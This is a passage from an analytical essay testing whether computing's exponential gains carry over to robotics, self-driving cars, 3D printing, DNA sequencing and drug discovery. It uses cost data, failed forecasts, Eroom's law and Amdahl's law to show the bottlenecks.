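In the first column, cheaper computing saves $3,300 in the first year and about $90 in the tenth. After that the price is almost flat, however fast chips improve. In the second column, the robot's price soon falls by about 5 percent a year, the same rate as the parts that get cheaper more slowly. Cheaper computing alone could cut the price tenfold only if computing made up at least 90 percent of the cost. In factories, computing's share is much smaller than a fifth, because the arm accounts for only about a third of the cost of a working system. The rest goes to software, installation and surrounding equipment.

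Optimists have two good replies. The first is Wright's law. If humanoid production grows fivefold in a year and costs fall 20 percent with each doubling, parts made only for humanoids could become about 40 percent cheaper in that year. Ordinary motors and bearings would not get that much cheaper, since factories have already made billions of them. The second is that progress should be measured by what robots can do, not by their price. A $40,000 robot that learns to do ten jobs instead of one becomes far better value at the same price, so the case for rapid progress rests mainly on skill.

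### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in his 1988 book that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, which refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it difficult. The paradox is a generalization from striking examples, and nobody has tested it on a list of tasks chosen in advance. It has held up well as a warning to forecasters, since AI now proves theorems while few robots can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

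Moravec expected cheaper computing to close the gap between robots and humans. The amount of computing he estimated would match a human brain is now affordable, so something else must be limiting robots.

A lack of data is one obstacle. Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes, but nobody had recorded the movements and forces involved in washing a pan. Companies now have to pay for such recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of them, about as many hours as a person spends awake before turning 18. People made the recordings with handheld grippers instead of robots. The review *Physical AI* (2026) lists a larger collection from the company Generalist AI, with over 270,000 hours of data on handling real objects.

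At $20 an hour, the labor for 270,000 hours would cost $5.4 million. A thousand times as many hours would cost $5.4 billion and take 135,000 people a year. The biggest AI companies could afford that, but cheaper chips would not reduce the cost.

Robots also need to be far more reliable than chatbots. A robot that performs 1,000 actions a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them fails ten times a day, and a person has to deal with each failure. At 99.99 percent, it fails once every ten days. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that most research on scaling up robot learning has tried to make robots work with more objects and in more places, and that a robot can generalize well while remaining imprecise.

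Physical trials are slow, too. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a failure. If N is 10,000 and each attempt lasts a minute, the test takes about three weeks of nonstop operation, and a major software update can force the tester to start again. Using more robots shortens the test but costs more. Simulators run much faster than real time, but they reproduce friction and soft objects imperfectly.

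### Scaling laws for robot learning

Robot learning has begun to show scaling laws of its own, which is the best news for optimists. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested world models, which predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. Their errors fell predictably as training compute grew, both on recordings from real robots and in simulation. Larger models also tended to be better at controlling a real robot to grasp, lift and place objects.

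*Physical AI* lists similar results from elsewhere. In experiments on 500,000 hours of driving, error followed a power law in compute, and the models drove better in tests where their actions affected what happened next. Generalist AI reported a power law in the amount of data, but its small models stopped improving, and the evidence comes from a company blog post. In a 2026 test of skilled hand movements, pretraining on many tasks cut the data needed for a new task three- to fivefold. Results were mixed without extra training on the specific task.

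These laws are harder to use than the ones for language. Much of a robot's data consists of nearly identical movements, so a tenfold larger dataset may contain much less than ten times the information. *Mind to Hand* (2025) successfully predicted its model's error with a formula in which repeated data loses value. Its models also did poorly under realistic changes in lighting and viewpoint unless the training data included such variation. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that new environments and objects often help more than additional examples of the same situation. It adds that existing laws do not describe robots that keep learning after deployment.

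A scaling law for error is also not enough to forecast when robots will be useful. Predicting a date requires a second forecast of how fast companies will collect the data. Most of the laws also predict error rather than the share of jobs completed, and customers pay for completed jobs. The results so far justify expecting steady improvement as companies spend more, but they do not yet provide a doubling time for robot skill.

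### What humanoid robots sell for and do

Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster than any price in this field is falling, although estimates of the number sold vary widely. The market researcher IDC counted almost 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent in a year, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, along with a Chinese alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000. By comparison, factories install more than half a million conventional industrial robots a year.

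IDC's growth rate for humanoid shipments is a poor basis for a long forecast. If it continued, by about 2034 manufacturers would be shipping enough humanoids every six months to give one to each person on Earth. Even professional forecasts for the current year have changed a lot. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

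The market leader, AgiBot, took in nearly $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since the revenue may include other products. At that price, a humanoid that could replace a worker would sell easily, so the modest sales suggest that few can. Many of the uses that manufacturers publicize are demonstrations or trial production lines.

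In November 2025, the American company Figure published one of the more detailed accounts of humanoid robots at work, covering eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour, and the standard was to place over 99 percent of them correctly. A robot that just met this standard would misplace a part about every 80 minutes. The forearm, crowded with motors and wiring, broke down most often. This was real factory work, but a single repetitive task in a fixed place, and conventional robots have done similar work for decades.

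### Self-driving cars

Cars are the best test of robot forecasts because companies named dates, spent billions of dollars and recorded the results.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, Google's former project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
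| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel, built in high volume for ride services | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its Cruise unit began in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

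All four dates passed without the promised result, but that alone does not show whether progress was slow or had never been exponential. A later date would correct the forecast only if the exponential trend is real.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a test driver had to take over from the software. Google reported an average of 1,244 miles between takeovers for 2015, and 5,128 in its second report. By 2020 Google's self-driving project, by then called Waymo, reported 29,945. The distance had grown 24-fold in five years, doubling about every 13 months, which is faster than AI chips have recently improved.

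The starting point was very low. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, 400 times the distance between takeovers in the first report. With that as a rough target, the first two reports alone imply a doubling time of six months and a date of about 2020, just when the industry was promising driverless cars. All the reports up to 2020 imply about 2025. The measure is crude, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash and each company decided which ones to report. Still, a single good year can bring such a forecast forward by five years.

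Waymo's paid rides grew from 100,000 a week in August 2024 to more than half a million in November 2026, a doubling time of a little under a year. The company found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so old miles may be a poor guide to the current system. He adds that people still help the cars remotely.

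The figures are strong evidence on injuries but weaker on deaths. Americans have roughly one traffic death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over 270 million miles. By the 3N rule, a fleet must drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. Waymo took until 2026 to drive that far, and faster processors would not have let it cover the distance sooner.

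Rare situations remain a problem for driverless cars. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had changed its software after similar incidents in May, but cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

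Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars after its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company had no final remedy. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the cars still carry passengers on city streets. But a low average crash rate did not guarantee that the cars could handle an unusual arrangement of cones. These failures matter more than the number of city rides for forecasting self-driving trucks, which spend most of their time on freeways.

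Brin's forecast was therefore about three years early for a limited service in one suburb. The 2010s forecasts of a car that can drive almost anywhere in any conditions have still not come true. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was much further off, since Waymo's recall six years later covered fewer than half a percent of that number.

### Gershenfeld's digital fabrication

Neil Gershenfeld's case for exponential manufacturing starts from the history of communication. An analog telephone signal accumulates noise at every stage. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a digital message can be corrected along the way. As long as the noise stays below a threshold, a modest amount of extra signal makes errors exponentially rarer. John von Neumann extended the idea to computers, which can calculate reliably with unreliable parts.

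Gershenfeld argues that fabrication has not yet made this change. A 3D printer follows a digital file, but it squeezes out plastic in a continuous stream, and an error in one layer carries over to the next. In his strict sense, digital fabrication means assembling objects from small standard parts that click together like Lego bricks. The parts correct small errors in positioning, so the finished object can be more accurate than the hand or machine that built it. Parts made of different materials can be combined, and they can be taken apart and reused. Living cells already build proteins this way, from a standard set of 20 amino acids.

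If machines of this kind could assemble copies of themselves, their number could grow exponentially. This gives Gershenfeld a reason to expect exponential growth, which many forecasts based on a curve lack. But such assemblers are still laboratory projects, and his evidence for the doubling does not come from them.

That evidence is the number of fab labs, which are community workshops with laser cutters, milling machines, 3D printers and electronics equipment. Gershenfeld's group at MIT set up the first in 2003, and there were about 1,000 by 2017. That is ten doublings in 14 years, or one every 17 months. Gershenfeld calls the pattern "Lass' law" after Sherry Lassiter, who runs the foundation that supports the labs. He usually gives the doubling time as a year and a half.

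At that pace, there would have been about 40,000 labs in 2025. The foundation counted roughly 2,500 in the mid-2020s, which implies a doubling time of about six years since 2017. The trend faded here, whereas in self-driving the trend continued but results came later than forecast.

The number of fab labs was also a weak substitute for Moore's count of components on a chip, which tracked a product that was getting cheaper per component. The number of labs depends on how many cities and universities have found the money for one, so it has an obvious ceiling and is a poor guide to what the machines can make. Gershenfeld expected growth to move from labs to personal machines and eventually to assemblers, much like Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but the shift to personal machines has not happened so far.

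### How fast 3D printing improves

*Is There a Moore's Law for 3D Printing?* (Benson, Triulzi and Magee, 2018) estimated that 3D printing improved by an average of 29 percent a year. The rate was 33 to 35 percent for inkjet-powder printing and the laser sintering of metal, and 17 to 21 percent for the laser sintering of plastics and fused filament printing, the method most home printers use. Azhar relies on the paper when calling 3D printing an exponential technology.

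The rates describe technical performance rather than price, and most come from patent citations. Alves de Campos, Torres Ferreira and colleagues (2024) checked one of the estimates against the specifications of commercial machines that fuse metal powder. They combined the most important specifications into a single measure, which rose by 26.8 percent a year. The patent-based estimate of 33.3 percent was somewhat too high but broadly right. Over ten years, the measured rate gives an 11-fold gain, compared with 18-fold at the patent-based rate.

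Speed records agree with the direct measurement. Gutowski, Jiang and Cooper (2017), in *Note on the Rate and Energy Efficiency Limits for Additive Manufacturing*, found that laser metal printers had become about ten times faster in a decade, or 26 percent a year. Printers that extrude plastic had become more than 100 times faster, which is at least 58 percent a year and matches computing. But Gutowski and colleagues show that heat limits the speed of both processes, because there is a limit to how fast material can melt and solidify. Large extruders gain much of their speed by laying down thick beads of plastic, which reduces fine detail.

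Size is another constraint. In DirectIndustry's example, a cube takes 64 hours to print, but one half as wide takes eight because it has an eighth of the volume. Carl Bass, then head of the design software company Autodesk, said that although his 3D printer had microprocessors, "Moore's Law doesn't apply." He expected dramatic improvements, but engineers would have to invent each one instead of waiting for faster chips.

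### A fabricator in every home

In the early 2010s, several companies expected 3D printers to enter homes as personal computers had. *The Moore's Law of 3D Printing* reports a prediction by the head of 3D Systems, a leading manufacturer, that the printers would become household appliances. His company sold a $1,300 home printer called the Cube but stopped making it at the end of 2015.

The price forecast came true. A good home 3D printer now costs a few hundred dollars, and the market researcher CONTEXT counted more than a million cheap printers shipped in the first quarter of 2025. That rate, about four million a year, is still only one printer a year for every 500 or so households in the world. Most buyers are hobbyists, schools and small businesses.

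Cheap 3D printers did not become common appliances because few households need many small plastic objects, and a shop can usually deliver a better one for less. The owner also has to find or draw a design, wait hours for the print and sometimes start again. Filament printers remain limited to making things out of filament, while personal computers gained new uses with each new program. According to the trade commentary *why is 3d printing developing at a snails pace*, little has fundamentally changed since 2009 except that these printers have become much cheaper. Much of that price drop came from the expiry of a key patent in 2009, a one-time event that let competitors in.

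Manufacturers found better uses for 3D printing. They print almost all custom hearing-aid shells, as well as molds for clear dental aligners and aircraft parts that would be hard to machine. Azhar cites a small satellite's frame, where printing replaced 125 parts with one and halved the weight. In these cases the customer pays for an unusual shape or a personal fit, so a slow machine can still be worthwhile. Yet the 3D-printing industry's revenue, around $15 billion a year, is about a thousandth of the value that manufacturing adds to the world economy.

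### When a physical technology keeps pace with computing

A few physical technologies have improved as fast as chips, and all of them can do the same job at a smaller size. A hard disk stores the same file in a smaller patch of magnetic material, and a lidar measures the same distance with a smaller laser. Solar cells also consist mostly of silicon, but a solar panel has to cover a large area to catch sunlight. Its makers cannot fit a thousand times as many panels onto one wafer, so its price has fallen far more slowly than the price of transistors. A robot that lifts 20-kilogram boxes has the same problem because the weight it must lift stays the same.

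The fast-improving part must also account for nearly all of the cost, and keep doing so. This is hard to sustain because every price cut in that part increases the slower-improving parts' share of the cost. Redesign can help if it removes those slower-improving parts, as when lidar makers replaced spinning mirrors and hand-aligned lasers with chips.

Extrapolating from computing growth to robot skill requires that a computer can supply most of the practice and check the result. Drones that race around a known course meet this condition fairly well, because simulators model flight accurately and a clock measures success. A robot that cares for a frail person does not, because mistakes are dangerous and much of the practice has to involve people.

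Finally, exponential growth in robotics requires customers to keep buying more robots, as they did with transistors, but even a household that wants a second robot will probably not want a thousand.

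## Biology and medicine

DNA sequencing is the best case for the claim that computing's exponential growth carries over to other fields. For a few years, the cost of sequencing DNA (reading the order of its four chemical bases) fell far faster than the price of computing ever has. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory tools became vastly cheaper and faster.

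### The cost of reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centers it funds. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a roughly 180,000-fold drop. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold. The rates below are calculated from the institute's figures and are not adjusted for inflation.

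| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 – October 2015 | $7,700 to $1,250 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 12% | 5 years |

Until late 2007 the centers used Sanger sequencing, which reads at most a few hundred DNA fragments at a time. Their data from January 2008 onward come from machines that read millions at once. The cost per genome fell from around $3 million that January to around $750,000 within the year, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Software has to fit the short fragments together, so cheap computing was necessary, but the savings came mainly from the new way of reading them.

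In February 2014, the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson wrote in a synthesis.cc post, *Time for new cost curves 2014*, that prices had "stopped falling precipitously." One more large drop in mid-2015 accounts for most of the decline in the table's third row. After that, sequencing improved more slowly than computing. Many analysts blame weak competition, since Illumina sold about 80 percent of the machines.

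Competition has since returned, but official price data have not resumed. In a November 2026 archive of the site, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still ended in 2022, so later prices come from the manufacturers. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024, since updated) lists a $200 genome from Illumina and an $80 genome from Ultima Genomics. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a benchtop machine for sequencing genomes at $100 each.

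If the cost of sequencing a genome fell from $525 to between $80 and $100 in about four years, it would again be falling as fast as the cost of computing. But the lower figure is an advertised price, which usually covers only the chemicals used on a large machine running at full capacity. NHGRI's $525 also includes labor, overhead and the machines themselves, so the real fall is smaller. Neither figure includes interpreting a patient's genome, which can cost more than sequencing it.

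### A forecast made in 2013

Farmer and Lafond give DNA sequencing a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, both the largest in their data. They used one figure a year for 13 years, starting in September 2001, so their series ends in October 2013. NHGRI's costs for those two dates, adjusted for inflation, reproduce the drift. A ten-year forecast from that point works out as follows:

1. The expected change in the logarithm of cost is 10 × −0.84, or −8.4, which is a median fall of about 4,400-fold. A genome that cost $5,100 in 2013 would cost little more than a dollar in 2023.
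2. With 12 yearly changes and independent shocks, the error formula gives a standard deviation of 3.55, or a factor of 35 either way. The one-standard-deviation range runs from 130-fold to 160,000-fold.
3. If shocks partly carry over from year to year, the range widens to between 39-fold and 500,000-fold.

By May 2022 the cost of sequencing had fallen just under tenfold, or about twelvefold after inflation. The median forecast was a fall of about 1,400-fold, which was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100. The outcome was still only 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations from the median, depending on how one treats the shocks. The forecast's stated uncertainty was therefore reasonable, but the range was too wide to help a hospital decide when to start sequencing every patient.

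Nearly half of the total fall, measured in halvings, happened in two of the twelve years, from October 2007 to October 2009. Extrapolating the average rate therefore assumes that the gains from a one-time change of machines will recur. Leaving those two years out lowers the forecast for May 2022 to about 90-fold, which is much closer but still far too high.

A forecaster who extended only the steepest fall in sequencing costs, from 2007 to 2011, would have predicted that a genome would cost a thirtieth of a cent by 2021. Extending the Sanger sequencing trend in October 2007 would instead have overestimated the 2022 cost at about $14,000, 27 times the actual figure. A safer method is to estimate how fast current machines are improving and treat the arrival of a new kind of machine as a separate event with its own probability.

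### Writing DNA

Carlson began collecting prices and productivity figures for reading and writing DNA in 2000, when he had to telephone laboratories to get them. A reviewer of his first paper on the subject objected that they were "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially." Kurzweil later cited his graphs, which became known as Carlson curves, although Carlson (2022), in *DNA synthesis cost data*, calls them "just data rather than a law of the universe."

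Manufacturers usually synthesize DNA by making short strands chemically and joining them into genes. In Carlson's table, the price of short strands fell from 15 cents a base in 2003 to 5 cents in 2017, or between 7 and 8 percent a year. The price of finished genes fell from $4 a base to 2 cents, or about 32 percent a year, which is close to Moore's law. Over the same period, NHGRI's figure for the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 30,000-fold, compared with 200-fold for the price of synthesized genes.

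The table shows the price of sequencing falling a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, but NHGRI recorded less than a fivefold fall over the same period. The units may have changed, or a digit may be wrong. Carlson himself recommends NHGRI's figures for sequencing.

The price of synthetic genes does not seem to have kept falling at the old rate of 32 percent a year, which would have taken it from 2 cents a base in 2017 to less than a tenth of a cent by 2026. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) describes 7 cents a base as a radical price cut. Elegen sells unusually long and accurate DNA, so the comparison is loose, but the article says other companies charge the same for lower quality.

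Carlson's latest curves are in synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025). For reading DNA, they use Ultima's UG 100, which can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, reading each one 30 times over, or about 7 trillion bases a day. Starting a run takes a person about an hour. For writing DNA, the productivity curve stops, because "no new synthesis instruments, and no relevant performance figures, have been released since 2008." Companies have surely improved their in-house machines, but forecasters have no public data on them to extrapolate. Current prices are also uncertain, with estimates for short strands made on arrays, a newer method, ranging from a thousandth of a cent to a tenth of a cent per base.

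Demand explains much of the difference. Chip buyers kept wanting more transistors, but a company that has chosen a gene in principle needs only one copy, because cells can reproduce it and make billions of dollars' worth of product. Carlson estimates that prices fell about as fast as orders grew, leaving the industry's revenue almost flat for ten years. Many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. Carlson thinks storing computer data in DNA could finally create a business in which revenue depends on the number of bases sold.

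Competition also affected the pace of improvement. *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* (Carlson, 2018) contrasts DNA sequencing, where several technologies competed, with the "technological monoculture" of synthesis. Sequencing and synthesis therefore improved at very different rates, even though both were done in the same laboratories, on the same molecule and with the same access to cheap computers.

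### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues compared the drug industry's research spending since 1950, adjusted for inflation, with how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. They found that the number of approvals per dollar had halved about every nine years. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backward. Drug research became less efficient even though cheap sequencing, computer-aided design and robots that test thousands of compounds a day should have helped companies find drugs.

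The measure is crude because it counts a vaccine that ends a pandemic and a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life as one approval each, and because the FDA demands more evidence today than it did in the 1950s. But a hundredfold decline is too large for these problems to explain fully, and financial measures also show a decline. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* notes that the industry's profits have fallen from about twice its research spending in the early 1960s to less than its research spending now.

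Scannell and his colleagues originally blamed several things, including more cautious regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and money, too much faith in mass screening, and the need for a new drug to compete with every good drug that came before it. In his later essay, Scannell gives competition from older drugs the most weight. Once a patent expires, the drug works as well as ever, but its price often falls to about a tenth of its old level. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now. Companies therefore turn to diseases without good cheap treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's, and these are mostly the ones researchers understand least.

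For those diseases, the laboratory tests are poor guides to what will work in people. Scannell calls a test's ability to rank drugs as patients would the test's predictive validity, and he argues that it matters more than the number of drugs tested. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that test scores and true effectiveness both follow bell curves:

1. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the test, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.
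2. The expected true effectiveness of the winner is its score multiplied by the correlation between the test and results in patients.
3. If that correlation is 0.4, screening 100 candidates gives a drug 1.0 standard deviation above average, and screening 10,000 gives 1.5.
4. If the correlation is 0.7, screening only 100 gives almost 1.8.

A better test therefore helps more than a hundred times as much screening. Exponential progress made screening cheaper but did little to improve the tests. Companies have little incentive to improve them, because once a better test has led to a drug that works in people, competitors can copy the idea without paying for the test.

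Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. On the old trend, a billion dollars would have bought half as many new drugs in 2019 as in 2010, but it bought somewhat more. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 drugs a year and now approves about twice as many. Scannell calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier decline, and each new drug now treats fewer patients on average, partly because companies have moved into rare diseases.

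Cheap sequencing probably contributed to that. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory test that predicts their response to treatment fairly well. Genetics has helped less with common diseases such as diabetes, which involve many genes and other factors. The claim that exponential progress would carry over to medicine was therefore partly right, since it held for diseases in which reading DNA had been the slow step.

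### AI-designed drugs

AlphaFold 2's protein structures sped up another step by making it easier for chemists to design a molecule that fits a protein. But chemists can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will make a patient better. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up in 2021 to develop drugs with this technology, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of July the company had not yet disclosed a drug for human trials, and had pushed back its target for starting them from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

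Other companies are further along. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, but three were close enough to approval to have dates.

| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Early 2027 |
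| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | October 2029 |

In zasocitinib's final trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. It will probably be announced as the first AI drug if the FDA approves it, but its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations, and their head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use." Rentosertib is a better test of AI, but the evidence for it is still limited. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters in those on the top dose and fell by 20 milliliters in those on the placebo.

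The most cited analysis of success rates for AI-discovered drugs is by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes its results. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug seems to work, 4 of 10 did. The phase 1 rate of 87 percent is well above the historical 40 to 65 percent, while the phase 2 rate is about average. With so few drugs, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 68 to 97 percent for phase 1 and 12 to 74 percent for phase 2.

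*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, attributes the pattern to AI being able to design molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but not yet to identify which targets matter in a disease. This fits Scannell's argument. Even the phase 1 advantage is disputed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI drug programs work on well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

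Further clinical data are arriving slowly. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. The failures include the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that its developers abandoned in 2022.

About 10 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 currently reach the market, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review. If the phase 1 advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, a phase 1 success rate of 87 percent would raise that share to between 13 and 22 percent. At best, this would double the number of approvals per drug tested and undo about nine years of Eroom's law. The financial saving would be smaller, because phase 1 trials cost less than later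 ones.

### How much faster trials could go

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a finished molecule for its drug rentosertib, and that four to five years is typical. Insilico therefore saved about three years. The first human trial began in 2021 and results from the last are expected in late 2029, so human testing will probably take more than five times as long as discovery did. Eliminating the discovery time entirely would save only another year and a half.

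Optimists therefore look for time savings in the trials themselves, and rentosertib's schedule suggests there are some to be found. The phase 3 trial gave its first dose in September 2026, and its main results are expected 37 months later, but each patient takes the drug for only a year. Much of the remaining time is spent finding 320 suitable patients at 47 hospitals. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Innovation* argues that AI can improve recruitment, trial design and data handling. If AI made it possible to recruit all the patients at once, this trial could finish in little more than a year. Finishing sooner would require a shorter treatment or an earlier sign of success that regulators trust.

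The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast testing can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine that December. Moderna overlapped its trial phases, volunteers were plentiful, and the virus was spreading so widely that differences in infection between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within months. A company testing a drug for a slow or rare disease won't have as many volunteers or get results as quickly. It can still overlap trial phases, but it loses a great deal of money if the drug fails.

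Raising success rates would help more than shortening trials, because most of the time and money goes into drugs that fail. One promising way to raise them is to choose drug targets that have support from human genetics. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with such targets are 2.6 times as likely to succeed. AI could therefore raise the phase 2 success rate by using cheaply sequenced genomes to choose better targets, but it has not visibly done so yet.

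Kurzweil's simulated trials would remove the delay. But simulated patients, like other tests, need predictive validity, which developers can establish only by comparing the simulated results with those of real trials. Developers would have the most data for diseases that medicine already understands. For other diseases, the existing data are too poor to learn from, as Scannell says of AI in general.

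### Life expectancy

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019. In his 2001 essay he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. People now call this point "longevity escape velocity," and he expects careful, well-informed people to reach it in the early 2030s.

US life expectancy was about 77 years in 2001 and 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly one month per year. It fell by more than two years during the pandemic and then recovered. World life expectancy rose faster, from about 67 to 73, though no country is near 100. Much of the world gain came from preventing child deaths and treating HIV, which poorer countries could do with existing medicine.

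Part of the difficulty is that an exponential decline in the risk of death would raise life expectancy only at a steady rate. An adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk that a 62-year-old faces now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Halving the risk again would add about another eight years.

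To add one year to life expectancy every year, medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every adult age by about 8 percent annually. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 1 percent a year from 2001 to 2019. For Kurzweil's forecast for the early 2030s to come true, the decline would have to become about eight times as fast within a few years.

He can reply that the past rate is a poor guide because earlier medicine treated one disease at a time, whereas AI will find ways to repair aging itself. The record doesn't rule that out, but such treatments would also have to go through trials. A drug that entered phase 1 in 2027 and moved at rentosertib's expected pace would reach patients around 2036, and researchers would need more time to see whether it kept healthy people alive.

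## From technical capability to economic and social effects

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Average US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during that time, and none of them had a lasting effect on the growth rate. A forecaster who had known in 1970 exactly how cheap computing would become could therefore still have been badly wrong about the economy.

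### The bottleneck formula

Suppose one step takes up a fraction s of a process and becomes k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If a share s of a process's duration is sped up by a factor of k, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The denominator is the new duration as a share of the old one. The unchanged part still takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/k. If half of a ten-day process becomes instantaneous, five days remain, so the whole process is only twice as fast.

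| Share of the process that speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the top row, the first tenfold improvement brings almost all the benefit, and the next hundredfold adds very little. Extending the technology from 90 to 99 percent of the process raises the limit tenfold. Forecasters therefore usually learn more from how much of the work a technology covers than from how fast it improves.

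The formula also works for costs. The forecaster who expected construction robots to halve the cost of a house by 2036 could have used it to check her claim. If on-site labor is 40 percent of the cost and robots do all of it for free, the house costs only 40 percent less. Her forecast would then fail even if the robots worked perfectly, unless land or materials also got cheaper.

The limit applies only while the process keeps its shape. Moderna got around part of it by overlapping the phases of its vaccine trial.

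### When a cheaper good takes a smaller share

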